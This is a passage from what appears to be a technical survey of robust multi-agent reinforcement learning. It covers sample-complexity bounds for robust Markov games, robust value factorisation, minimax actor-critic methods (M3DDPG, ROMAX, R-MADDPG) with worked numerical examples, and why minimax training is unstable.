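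This ball-shaped set also avoids the hardness result. In the hard construction, each player's average error depends on both players' policies, so the errors can encode a second game. With the ball, each player's penalty depends only on that player's own policy, so the penalised game is still zero-sum. McMahan and colleagues prove that two-player zero-sum games of this kind can be solved in polynomial time, and that the class includes games with common ball-shaped sets of reward errors. Working backward from the last step extends the result to games with many steps.

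The polynomial-time result covers only uncertain rewards. Uncertain dynamics also turn into a penalty, but for ball-shaped uncertainty sets that penalty grows with the values of the possible next states, so a fixed penalty on the policy cannot reproduce it.

Many training algorithms use an entropy regulariser, which rewards a policy for staying random. McMahan and colleagues also match this regulariser to a robust game, but the game's uncertainty set depends on the policy. The errors allowed in an action's reward vary with how often the policy takes that action, so the designer cannot specify which errors the policy will be protected against until training has finished.

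### Why robustness makes many agents expensive

Now suppose that the nominal dynamics are unknown but a simulator can sample from them. Each sample takes one query, in which the learner specifies a step, a state and a joint action, and the simulator returns a next state. The learner aims to find an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its worst-case reward by more than $\varepsilon$.

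The most direct method, from Shi and colleagues, queries every combination of step, state and joint action equally often, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and runs the backward calculation on the estimates. Robustness does not increase the number of samples needed. For radii above roughly $1/H$, the method needs fewer samples than its counterpart for ordinary games, because robust values vary less from state to state. The main difficulty is that the number of samples grows with the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions in every state. This problem is known as the curse of many agents, or the curse of multiagency.

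In ordinary games, agents can avoid sampling every combination of their actions. Each agent can treat the others as part of the environment and record only what follows its own actions, so the number of samples grows with the size of the individual action sets. This works because an ordinary expected value is linear in the transition probabilities, so averaging the values over the other agents' actions gives the same result as averaging the dynamics first and then taking the value.

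*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) uses a two-state example to show that worst-case values are not linear in the transition probabilities. The states are worth 0 and 1, and the uncertainty radius is 1/2, so the adversary can move up to 1/2 of the probability to the worse state. The other agents choose with equal probability between an action that always leads to the state worth 0 and one that always leads to the state worth 1. The worst-case value is 0 for the first action and 1/2 for the second, which average to 1/4. But if the adversary acts on the averaged transition, which reaches each state with probability 1/2, it can move all the probability to the worse state, and the worst-case value is 0.

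If the agent ignores what the others did, it sees averaged dynamics that lead to the good state half the time and the bad state half the time. The adversary can then shift all the probability of the good state to the bad state, so the worst-case value is 0. The adversary gains from the averaging because it no longer wastes half its budget on an outcome that is already as bad as possible.

The example also rules out learning from one next state at a time. Suppose a formula assigned a number to each observed next state and was correct on average for every possible dynamics. To be correct in the two cases where the next state is certain, it would have to assign 0 to the bad state and 1/2 to the good one. Under the averaged dynamics it would then give 1/4 on average, but the correct value is 0.

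### Getting around the joint actions

Two earlier methods avoid the problem by changing the uncertainty set. Jiao and Li use a contamination set, in which the adversary replaces a fixed fraction $\theta$ of every transition with an arbitrary distribution. The adversary always does best by sending that fraction to the worst state, so the worst-case value is linear again. In the two-state example with $\theta = 1/2$, both orders of averaging give 1/4.

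Robust-Q-FTRL, a second 2024 algorithm by Shi and others, instead centres each agent's total-variation ball on the dynamics averaged over the other agents' actions. This makes the value in the example 0 by definition, but it also means that an agent's uncertainty set moves whenever its teammates change their policies.

Wang keeps the original set and changes the sampling. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, and at each state the agents repeatedly play a one-shot game. In every round, each agent draws an action from its current mixed strategy, and the simulator returns a batch of $n$ next states for the resulting joint action. All the agents use the same batch, but each calculates a worst-case value with its own radius and shifts probability towards actions that have done well. The average of the strategies over all rounds is an approximate robust coarse correlated equilibrium.

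A batch of $n$ samples gives a biased estimate, but the bias is at most $\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$ times the difference between the best and worst next-state values, however many states there are. If those values range from 0 to 1, a batch of 100 samples keeps the bias at or below 0.05. The batch size and the number of rounds both grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the total number of samples grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$.

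The table gives the bounds for ten agents with five actions each, a mission of $H = 10$ steps, and a radius (or contamination level) of 0.1. $S$ is the number of states, $A_i$ is the number of actions agent $i$ has, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest $A_i$. $D = \min(H, 1/\text{smallest radius})$, which is 10 here. The last two columns leave out the factor $S$.

| Method | Uncertainty set | Samples needed | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
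|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | total variation, for each joint action | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $9.8\times10^{10}$ | $9.8\times10^{12}$ |
| Jiao and Li | contamination | $SH^3D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $5\times10^{5}$ | $5\times10^{7}$ |
| Robust-Q-FTRL | total variation, around averaged dynamics | $SH^6D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ | $5\times10^{8}$ | $5\times10^{12}$ |
| Wang | total variation, for each joint action | $SA_{\max}H^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ | $5\times10^{9}$ | $5\times10^{13}$ |

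The first and last rows cover the same uncertainty set. With ten agents and an error of 1, which is a tenth of the maximum reward, Wang's bound is about 20 times smaller than the older one. At an error of 0.1, the older bound is 5 times smaller, and the two are equal at an error of about 0.23. With 12 agents, Wang's bound is about 5 times smaller even at an error of 0.1. Regardless of the game's size, the older method can also find Nash and correlated equilibria, while the other three find only coarse correlated ones.

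These figures are upper bounds on the number of samples needed and omit constants and logarithmic factors, so a factor of 20 between two of them may not hold in practice. The constant in Wang's theorem can be taken as 8,224, which would raise the $5\times10^9$ samples per state to about $4\times10^{13}$ before the logarithm. No one knows how many of these samples are unavoidable. Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound for their way of sampling that contains $A_{\max}$ where their upper bound has the full product, and Wang's upper bound exceeds that lower bound by a factor of $H^2D^3/\varepsilon^2$.

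The factor $S$ can itself grow exponentially with the number of agents. Ten drones on a 10-by-10 grid have $10^{20}$ possible joint positions, and every method in the table has to sample at each of them. All four methods also assume a simulator that the learner can set to any state at any time, including states a real flight would almost never reach.

### Learning by live interaction

A learner without such a simulator has to fly each mission from start to finish and learn from what happens. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures how well it learns by its regret, the total over all missions of how far the team's policy was from a robust equilibrium. If the learner improves, its regret grows more slowly than the number of missions.

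Learning only from flights under the nominal dynamics can be impossible with a total-variation ball, because the adversary may send the team to a state that those dynamics never reach, and the learner never finds out what that state is worth. Farhat and colleagues construct a game in which every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of missions. To rule out such games, they assume that each agent has failure states, such as a crash, that give zero reward and that it can never leave. The learner then knows the worst outcome without visiting it. Under this assumption, their algorithm needs about as many samples as the simulator method of Shi and colleagues, including the factor for the number of joint actions.

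Measuring distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence avoids the assumption, because the divergence is infinite if the adversary uses a state the nominal dynamics exclude. But the resulting bound contains a factor of $e^{2H^2}$, which is about $10^{87}$ for a mission of $H = 10$ steps. Farhat and colleagues note that a factor based on the rarest possible transition can replace this one.

Farhat and colleagues also argue that dependence on the number of joint actions may be unavoidable in robust games, because finding the worst case seems to require knowing all the dynamics. Wang shows that this dependence can be avoided when a simulator is available and a coarse correlated equilibrium is enough. Whether it can be avoided in live interaction remains open. Farhat and colleagues support their argument with a lower bound for Nash equilibria, but Wang observes that exponential complexity is expected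 for these even without robustness.

### Large state spaces

To remove the factor $S$, the learner has to generalise from states it has sampled to states it has not. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) describes each pair of a state and an agent's own action by $d$ numerical features. It assumes that the nominal transition probabilities and rewards, averaged over the other agents' actions, are linear in these features. With a simulator, its algorithm needs on the order of $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples, regardless of the number of states or joint actions. For a ten-step mission, 100 features and an error of 1, that is $10^{15}$ samples in total.

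Their algorithm uses the same moving uncertainty set as Robust-Q-FTRL, so it does not solve the original problem for large state spaces. An earlier method by Zheng and Lin (2025) keeps the original set, but its features describe joint actions, and its complexity can again grow exponentially with the number of agents.

Gai and Shi also give a version for live interaction, with regret that grows only with the square root of the number of missions. In this version, the learner collects data under disturbed dynamics, chosen from the uncertainty set to approximate the worst case, rather than under nominal dynamics. This is feasible in a simulator with adjustable wind, but hardly feasible outdoors, where the wind can't be controlled.

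### What survives in deep networks

None of these sample bounds applies to neural networks, because they are not linear in a fixed set of features. Some of the theory's structure can still guide training, and *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to cooperative teams.

Value factorisation is a common way to train a team centrally and let its members act alone. Each agent has a network that rates its own actions based on its own history, and training combines these ratings into an estimate of the team's return. In VDN (value-decomposition networks), the estimate is the sum of the ratings. QMIX uses a learned function that never falls when an individual rating rises, and QTRAN relaxes this restriction. If the factorisation is correct, the agents can produce the team's best joint action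 by each taking their own highest-rated action. Ten agents with five actions each then compare 50 ratings in total instead of 9,765,625 joint actions.

Qu and colleagues show with a small example that letting each agent use its own worst-case ratings, the obvious way to make this robust, can go wrong. In the example, two agents have two actions each, and the environment follows one of two models.

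| Joint action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2, 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In both models, the value of a joint action is the sum of the two agents' ratings. Under model 1, agent 1 rates actions 1 and 2 at 0 and 0.3, and agent 2 rates them at 0.7 and 0.4. Under model 2, agent 1 rates them at 0.2 and 0.1, and agent 2 rates them at 0.5 and 0.6. Agent 1's worst-case ratings are therefore 0 and 0.1, so it takes action 2. Agent 2's are 0.5 and 0.4, so it takes action 1. This joint action guarantees only 0.6, although two others guarantee 0.7, because each agent has prepared for a different model.

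Qu and colleagues therefore base all the ratings on one shared model, the one that is worst for the team. They prove that the agents' separate choices then form the team's best worst-case joint action if the uncertainty set is rectangular and every model in it can be factorised. The second condition can fail even when the team factorises under every model the designer had in mind. This happens with VDN and QMIX in the example, because a rectangular set must also contain a third model, which combines the lower values from the last column of the table. VDN cannot represent these values as sums of individual ratings, because the two guaranteed values of 0.7 would have to add up to the same total as 0.4 and 0.6. QMIX cannot represent them either, because agent 1's better action depends on what agent 2 does.

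The change to the training code is small. Ordinary value factorisation trains the team's estimate towards the target $r + \gamma Q'$, where $Q'$ is the estimated value of the best joint action at the next step. With a contamination set of size $\rho$ and a failure state worth 0, the robust target is

$$r + \gamma(1-\rho)\,Q'.$$

This is ordinary training with a smaller discount factor. In the building-control experiment below, $\gamma$ is about 0.997, which gives a planning horizon of 288 five-minute steps, or one day. A contamination of 0.1 would shorten that horizon to about ten steps, or less than an hour. Such a team is robust only in that it gives less weight to future rewards. The total-variation version also trains an additional network to find the cap $\alpha$ from the worst-case formula for each state and joint action, so it does more than reduce the discount factor.

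Qu and colleagues tested both versions in a simulated building where agents control the heating and cooling. They trained each team under one set of conditions and tested it under others, with five training runs per method. They also compared GroupDR, an earlier robust method that trains on several environments. When both the climate and the season changed, the normalised rewards were as follows, with standard errors.

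| Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.440 ± 0.040 | 0.478 ± 0.052 | 0.654 ± 0.066 |
| GroupDR | 0.624 ± 0.056 | 0.383 ± 0.053 | 0.520 ± 0.049 |
| Total variation | 0.627 ± 0.049 | 0.520 ± 0.048 | 0.733 ± 0.026 |
| Contamination | 0.551 ± 0.039 | 0.500 ± 0.075 | 0.682 ± 0.026 |

Both robust versions beat ordinary training in every column, by between 4% and 43%. Only the VDN gains clearly exceed the variation between training runs, and with VDN, GroupDR did as well as the total-variation version. When only the season changed, the total-variation version raised the reward from 0.877 to 0.898 for VDN, from 0.895 to 0.916 for QMIX and from 0.816 to 0.861 for QTRAN.

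The researchers chose the radius $\rho$ by testing performance in two environments with a different climate from the training environment. This is sensible, but it means the radius is tuned to likely shifts rather than measured as a limit on how wrong the simulator can be. A trained network also only approximates the robust value, and a high average reward in a few chosen environments does not show that this approximation is a guaranteed lower bound on performance.

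The second test was a StarCraft II battle in which the team's observations of enemy positions contained heavy random noise. Small values of $\rho$ clearly raised the win rate over ordinary training. Performance fell as $\rho$ increased further, which Qu and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. The noise changed only what the agents saw, not the battle's dynamics, so the theorem about uncertain dynamics does not explain the improvement at small $\rho$.

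## Minimax actor-critic training against other agents' worst actions

Value factorisation works when each agent can rate a short list of actions, but a drone's motor commands can take any value in a range. MADDPG can handle such commands, and Li and colleagues turned it into a minimax method called M3DDPG (minimax multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). Its uncertainty set is the other agents' behaviour, and each agent trains as if all the others will choose the actions that hurt it most.

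### How MADDPG updates a policy

In MADDPG, each agent $i$ has a policy network $\mu_i$, the actor, that turns its observation $o_i$ into one action without any randomness. It also has its own critic $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1,\dots,a_N)$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is information about the state, such as all the agents' observations. Separate critics allow the agents to have different rewards, including opposed ones. The weights $\theta_i$ of the actor move in the direction

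$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mu_i(o_i)}{\partial \theta_i}\cdot\frac{\partial Q_i(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a})}{\partial a_i}\right].$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action, in which agent $i$'s own action is the one its current policy chooses. The second factor measures how the critic's estimate responds to a small change in agent $i$'s action, and the first converts that response into a change in the weights.

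The critic learns from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. For each one it moves towards the target

$$y = r_i + \gamma\,Q_i'(\mathbf{x}',a_1',\dots,a_N'),\qquad a_j'=\mu_j'(o_j'),$$

where $Q_i'$ and $\mu_j'$ are copies of the networks that lag behind the originals, so that the target does not jump at every update. Lowe and colleagues explain in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* why the critic needs everyone's actions. The next state depends on the actions themselves and not on the policies that produced them, so an old transition remains valid evidence about the environment after a teammate has changed its policy. The method still has weak points, among which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists stale replay data and critics that overfit.

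Lowe and colleagues tried to make the policies less dependent on their training partners by giving each agent several sub-policies and drawing one at random for each episode. The agents then train with more varied partners, but they still maximise their average return rather than their worst-case return.

### The minimax objective

M3DDPG replaces the others' expected actions with their most damaging ones. Its critic should satisfy

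$$Q_{M,i}(s,\mathbf{a}) = r_i(s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'_{-i}} Q_{M,i}\big(s',\mu_i(s'),a'_{-i}\big)\Big],$$

where $a'_{-i}$ stands for the next actions of all agents except $i$. This is the backward calculation of a robust Markov game, except that the adversary picks actions instead of transition probabilities. It chooses afresh in every state, so the set is rectangular. It also knows the full state and agent $i$'s action, and it coordinates all the other agents perfectly.

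Every agent has its own adversary of this kind. Drone A prepares for hostile drones B and C, while B prepares for hostile A and C. When the team is working normally, none of them is hostile, so this pessimism can reduce performance in cooperative tasks.

The minimax version changes MADDPG in two places. In the critic's target, the minimising actions replace the other agents' next actions. The actor's update evaluates the critic's gradient at the minimising actions, so the agent learns how to adjust its own action when the others choose the actions worst for it. Changing agent $i$'s action also changes the minimising actions, but at an exact interior minimum this has no first-order effect on the minimum value, so the actor's update can ignore it.

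### One gradient step in place of the minimum

Finding the exact minimum over continuous joint actions is intractable for a neural network, and even a run of gradient descent inside every update would be too slow. Li and colleagues therefore take one step:

$$\hat\epsilon_j = -\alpha\,\nabla_{a_j}Q_{M,i}(\mathbf{x},a_1,\dots,a_N),\qquad a_j^\star = a_j+\hat\epsilon_j .$$

This treats the critic as a straight line near the current actions. The idea comes from adversarial training of classifiers, where a similar step finds a small change to an input that misleads the network. It costs one additional gradient computation. A full training step then runs as follows:

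1. The agents act, with some exploration noise, and the program stores the transition.
2. For agent $i$, the program draws a batch of stored transitions and computes everyone's next actions with the lagging policies.
3. It shifts the other agents' next actions against agent $i$ by one gradient step, computes the target, and updates the critic.
4. It shifts the other agents' stored actions in the same way, recomputes agent $i$'s own action, and updates the actor.
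5. After doing this for every agent, it moves the lagging copies slightly towards the current networks.

An invented critic with a single teammate shows what the step can miss. Let the teammate's action $a$ lie between −1 and 1, let its current value be 0.2, and let

$$Q(a)=5-4a^2+a.$$

The slope at 0.2 is $-8(0.2)+1=-0.6$, so the critic's value falls as $a$ rises, and a step of length 0.1 leads to 0.3.

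| Search for the worst action | Action found | Critic's value |
|---|---|---|
| None (current action) | 0.2 | 5.04 |
| One step of length 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.94 |
| Repeated steps up to the limit | 1 | 2 |
| Exact minimum | −1 | 0 |

The step finds a loss of 0.1, but the true worst case is a loss of 5.04. More steps in the same direction would not reach the worst case, because the curve peaks at 0.125 and the search started on the wrong side of the peak. If the search had started at 0.1, repeated steps would have gone the other way and reached −1.

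The step is still exact for a small budget. Among all actions within 0.1 of the current one, 0.3 is the worst. The worst action lies to the right of the current one for every budget up to 0.95. M3DDPG is therefore better understood as protection against small changes in the other agents' actions than as a poor approximation to protection against all actions.

### Choosing the step size

The coefficient $\alpha$ acts as the perturbation budget. When $\alpha$ is zero, M3DDPG is the same as MADDPG. When $\alpha$ is large, the linear approximation becomes inaccurate and the agents may fail to learn good policies.

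A fixed multiple of the raw gradient is unreliable because the scale of the gradient changes during training. In the example, $\alpha=0.1$ would move the action by only 0.06, and a critic with values ten times as large would move it by 0.6. Li and colleagues found that this can make learning very unstable, so they divide the gradient $g$ by its length:

$$\hat\epsilon_j=-\alpha_j\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

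This is the step of 0.1 in the table. Some harder tasks remained unstable, which they suspect happened because action sizes can vary drastically within one episode, so a fixed shift sometimes overwhelms the action. Their alternative multiplies the step by $\lVert a_j\rVert$, which gives a move of 0.02 in the example. A teammate whose current action is zero therefore receives no disturbance.

$\alpha$ was chosen by grid search from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. In tasks with both opponents and teammates, only the opponents' actions need to be disturbed in principle, but also disturbing teammates' actions by a smaller amount improved the policies further.

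Step size matters when later researchers use M3DDPG for comparison. *SAJA* (2025), which attacks states and actions together, adapts M3DDPG as a defence for teams with one shared critic and sets the step to 0.001. With such a small step, the defence may behave much like plain MADDPG, and poor results would be weak evidence about how minimax training performs with a larger step.

### The 2019 experiments

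Li and colleagues tested M3DDPG in the particle world, a flat simulated space in which simple agents move around landmarks. They used four tasks:

- In covert communication, a speaker sends a message to a listener with a shared key, while an adversary tries to read it.
- In keep-away, two agents try to reach a landmark and push an adversary away from it.
- In physical deception, two agents try to reach one of two landmarks without revealing to an adversary which one is the target.
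- In predator-prey, three slow predators chase a faster prey around obstacles.

Every policy faced the same 2,500 configurations of landmarks and starting positions. In cross-play, agents trained with one method played against adversaries trained with the other. In all four tasks, the agents scored highest when M3DDPG agents played MADDPG adversaries and lowest when MADDPG agents played M3DDPG adversaries. Minimax training therefore produced stronger policies for both agents and adversaries.

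In a second, harsher test, the researchers froze the agents and trained a new adversary until its learning levelled off, with its reward set to the negative of theirs. The M3DDPG agents kept a higher reward in all four tasks. How much damage an adversary can do depends on the task. Without the key, it can hardly read the message, but in physical deception it can infer the target from the frozen agents' first moves.

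All four tasks include an opponent, so the experiments do not directly test a purely cooperative team such as the three drones. Li and colleagues warn that one gradient step explores only the *locally* worst situation, and that an M3DDPG agent may still behave badly against opponents with drastically different strategies. They suggest spending more computation on the inner minimum.

### ROMAX: a lower bound instead of a guess

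*ROMAX* (Sun, Kim and How, 2021) raises a more basic objection. Any action that a search finds gives an upper bound on the minimum, so the worst case in the example is at most 4.94. Training a policy to raise an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the minimum, so *ROMAX* computes a lower bound instead.

Their critic is a network of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input $z$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The kink at zero is what makes exact minimisation hard. If $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, ROMAX allows the output $x$ to be anything that satisfies

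$$x\ge 0,\qquad x\ge z,\qquad x\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

These conditions allow the true output and some impossible ones. With $l=-1$, $u=1$ and $z=0$, the true output is 0, but the relaxed unit may output anything up to 0.5. Minimising over this larger set is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly. The result cannot exceed the true minimum, because the larger set includes the true outputs.

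The implementation saves more time by combining two existing bounds, with at least nine-tenths of the weight on interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of each quantity separately. In the example, when $a$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, $-4a^2$ is at least −0.36 and $a$ is at least 0.1, so $Q$ is at least $5-0.36+0.1=4.74$. The true minimum on this range is 4.94. The bound is lower because it combines the lowest value of $-4a^2$, at $a=0.3$, with the lowest value of $a$, at $a=0.1$. For a radius of 0.5, the bound is 2.74 and the true minimum is 3.74.

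Because the bound can be very loose early in training, the actor maximises a mixture,

$$(1-\kappa_i)\,Q_i+\kappa_i\,\bar Q_i,$$

where $\bar Q_i$ is the lower bound and $\kappa_i$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The critic's target contains the same mixture. An iteration took 1.08 times as long as one of MADDPG.

Sun and colleagues call their method certifiably robust, but the certificate is narrow. It guarantees that the critic's output will not fall below $\bar Q_i$ while the other agents' actions stay within a ball around their current ones. The maximum radius in the experiments was 0.1, so the "globally" worst case they describe is global only inside that ball. The certificate also covers only the critic's estimate of return, not the return the agent will earn. Raising the lower bound guarantees only that the true minimum is no lower than that bound. It does not guarantee that the minimum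 is as high as possible, although their paper suggests it does.

The experiments used predator-prey and physical deception, with five training runs per method and 250 episodes for each pairing. In predator-prey, ROMAX prey lost the least reward against all three kinds of predator, and ROMAX predators earned the most against all three kinds of prey. The results for the two cooperating agents in physical deception were less uniform. The table gives their reward per step.

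| Adversary from | MADDPG agents | M3DDPG agents | ROMAX agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.482 | 0.248 | 0.338 |
| M3DDPG | 0.225 | 0.467 | 0.271 |
| ROMAX | 0.128 | 0.133 | 0.283 |
| Sum | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.892 |

The sums differ by less than their standard errors, which reach 0.15. In each row, the agents that had trained against the same kind of adversary scored highest. In both available comparisons against unfamiliar adversaries, ROMAX agents scored higher than the other team that was new to the adversary, but only their lead over M3DDPG clearly exceeds the standard errors.

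The researchers also froze the prey and trained new predators against it, using three random seeds. The ROMAX prey kept the highest return, while the M3DDPG and MADDPG prey performed about equally well. This appears to contradict Li and colleagues, though they froze the predators and retrained the prey instead. Sun and colleagues suggest that M3DDPG's step size was poorly tuned for the task. If so, M3DDPG may not help a designer who cannot tune the step size against the right opponent.

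### An adversary that changes the rewards

Zhang and colleagues applied the same actor-critic structure to uncertainty about rewards. Their algorithm, R-MADDPG, pairs each agent with a "nature" network that outputs a reward for every state and joint action. The critic learns from this reward instead of the observed one. The actor is trained to raise the return, and the nature network is trained to lower it.

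Nature's update needs only the gradient of the proposed reward, and no critic, because changing the reward does not alter where the agents go next. Without a constraint, nature would lower the reward indefinitely, so the researchers restrain it with a tuned penalty rather than a fixed limit. The penalty is $\eta$ times the squared difference between the proposed and observed rewards. Values of $\eta$ between 0.1 and 1 generally worked, while 0.001 and 0.01 were too weak to keep nature within the uncertainty set.

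Zhang and colleagues tested the methods by adding random noise to the rewards during training. In cooperative navigation with three agents, all methods reached a success rate near 1 without noise. As the noise grew, R-MADDPG kept a much higher success rate than MADDPG and M3DDPG. The comparison with M3DDPG is somewhat unfair because that method was not designed to handle wrong rewards. The researchers included it at the request of reviewers.

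In keep-away with correct rewards, the robust agent held the target for about 5 steps per episode, against about 17 for the other two methods. At the highest noise level it still managed about 5 steps, while the others fell to about 1.4. Its best result was about 10 steps, at a low level of noise. This may be because nature adds errors even when the rewards are correct, which would make the method better suited to noisy training than to clean training.

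Zhang and colleagues proved convergence only for a related tabular algorithm, which stores a value for every state and joint action. The proof covers two agents and requires, among other things, that every one-step game that arises during learning has an unusually well-behaved equilibrium. They call these conditions restrictive and present the theorem as a proof of concept.

### Why minimax training is unstable

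Ordinary training lowers a single loss, and it can usually stop at a point where no small change lowers it further. In minimax training, one side tries to lower a quantity while the other tries to raise it. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved that deciding whether such a problem has a solution is NP-hard in general. They also proved that even a local solution, where neither side gains from a small change, is PPAD-hard to find, but their proof needed constraints that tie the two sides' choices together. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem stays PPAD-hard when each side has its own separate limits. These results concern the hardest instances, and a particular drone task may be much easier. They rule out a fast method that works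 on every instance, unless all PPAD problems can be solved quickly.

A tiny game already shows the trouble. One player picks $x$ to minimise $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to maximise it, with the equilibrium at $(0,0)$. If both take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, the update is

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y+\eta x,$$

and the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ at every step. With $\eta=0.1$, the players circle the equilibrium and are about 1.6 times as far from it after 100 steps.

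*Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sidahmed and Chavdarova, 2024) tested MADDPG on rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and found that the policies eventually drifted away from it. With lookahead, which periodically moves all the networks part of the way back towards saved earlier versions, the policies settled close to the equilibrium. The paper also warns against trusting a flat reward curve, because some MADDPG agents reached a steady reward by repeating a few moves and tying, which a better opponent could easily exploit.

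M3DDPG avoids one source of cycling because its simulated adversary has no weights of its own. The program recomputes each attack from the current critic. The competing agents can still cycle as they adapt to one another, and the critic changes with the policies it evaluates.

Most work on this instability concerns single agents that face a learned adversary, as in the scheme of Pinto and colleagues. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this training goes wrong. An aggressive adversary keeps knocking a simulated walker over, so most of the training data shows a fallen body and little of it shows walking. The attacks also make the estimates of the base algorithm's two critics diverge, and because the algorithm always uses the lower estimate, large gaps bias the targets downwards.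 The paper's method penalises these gaps and also penalises the adversary for attacking a body that is already close to falling. In a running task with five training runs, returns were higher and steadier when the adversary eased off near a fall than when it ignored the risk of falling, and worse when it attacked harder.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, also study a single controller. An adversary that may raise the cost by any means tends to push as hard as it can, and these pushes can dominate training. They make it maximise the ratio

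$$\frac{\text{accumulated cost}}{\text{accumulated squared disturbance}}.$$

Doubling every push multiplies the denominator by four, so it raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. The controller still tries to reduce the ordinary cost.

Lee and Lee trained each method 20 times on two simulated pendulums and tested the controllers with constant forces. On the double pendulum without any force, the ratio method had a cost of 0.08, and the next-best method had 0.91. At a force of 4, the ratio method let the pendulum fall in 8% of episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for the five main alternatives. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit of 5, the pendulum fell in 78% of episodes and the method's cost advantage was marginal. On the easier single pendulum, the unregulated adversary of Pinto and colleagues produced a lower average cost than the ratio method both without a force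 and at a force of 6, though those differences were not statistically significant. Regulating the adversary seems to help most where a fall ends the episode. Lee and Lee state that the ratio gives no formal guarantee, and their tests used fixed forces without searching for the worst one.

A stronger inner search, as Li and colleagues proposed, may not solve the problem either. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) reports a toy classification task in which the theory is favourable and any point where both sides stop moving is a true solution. Training became less stable as the adversary took more steps per classifier update, and with 100 steps it failed to converge. ROMAX's interval bounds take little compute, but they also call for caution, because *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) identifies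 loose relaxations as one possible cause of unstable single-agent training.

### What remains of the guarantee

Unlike an exact minimax policy, a policy trained with M3DDPG does not guarantee a minimum return. Its critic estimates the return after a mild attack, and a worse attack may exist even within the budget.

The errors also add up over an episode, because each target contains the estimate for the next step. Suppose the one-step search overstates the inner minimum by $e$ every time. With the settings of Sun and colleagues, an episode of 25 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, the estimate at the first step can be too high by

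$$e\,(\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{24})\approx 21e.$$

Slack in a lower bound accumulates in the same way but makes the critic too pessimistic. If the bound had full weight, a slack of 0.2 per step, as in the interval example, could lower the first estimate by about 4.2.

ROMAX gives a lower bound on the critic's output. To turn it into a lower bound on the return, a designer would need to know how wrong the critic can be anywhere in the ball. The critic is trained mainly on actions that the agents have taken, whereas the minimisation selects actions with unusually low estimates, some of which may be low only because the critic is wrong there. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) adds that guarantees for ordinary multi-agent learning with general function approximators do not carry over directly to robust learning, partly because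 the data come from the nominal environment and do not show the worst-case values.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more stable training method, but the proof that it converges assumes a convex-concave objective and exact best responses. The problems the paper studies may satisfy neither assumption, and proving convergence for them remains an open challenge.

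A designer can still test the finished team by freezing its policies and training a new adversary against them. This is an ordinary learning problem because only the adversary is changing. The true worst case is at least as bad as the lowest return the adversary reaches, but a better adversary might succeed even where this one finds nothing. The random seed also matters. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) found in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that a single agent trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against three adversaries did much better against adversaries from other runs.

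Even with a perfect search for the worst actions, these methods protect drone A only against small shifts in what B and C do. A teammate whose motors have stopped is far outside the ball of radius 0.1 that they search, and that set doesn't include false readings from A's own sensors.

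## Perturbed observations: which guarantees exist and what training achieves

Theoretical guarantees are weaker for perturbed observations than for perturbed dynamics, even though a false observation does harm only through the actions an agent chooses because of it. An agent in a robust Markov game knows the current state and can prepare a separate response for each state, but an agent with a false observation cannot, so the existence theorem for robust equilibria no longer holds.

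### The state-adversarial Markov game

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, define a game for a team with a shared reward in which every agent has its own adversary. Adversary $i$ sees the true state $s$ and picks a false state $\rho^i$ from an admissible set $\mathcal{P}^i_s$, which always includes $s$ itself. Agent $i$ sees only $\rho^i$ and draws its action from $\pi^i(a^i\mid\rho^i)$. The reward and the next state still depend on the true state and the joint action. If $\chi$ stands for the adversaries' joint policy, the team's expected return from state $s$ is

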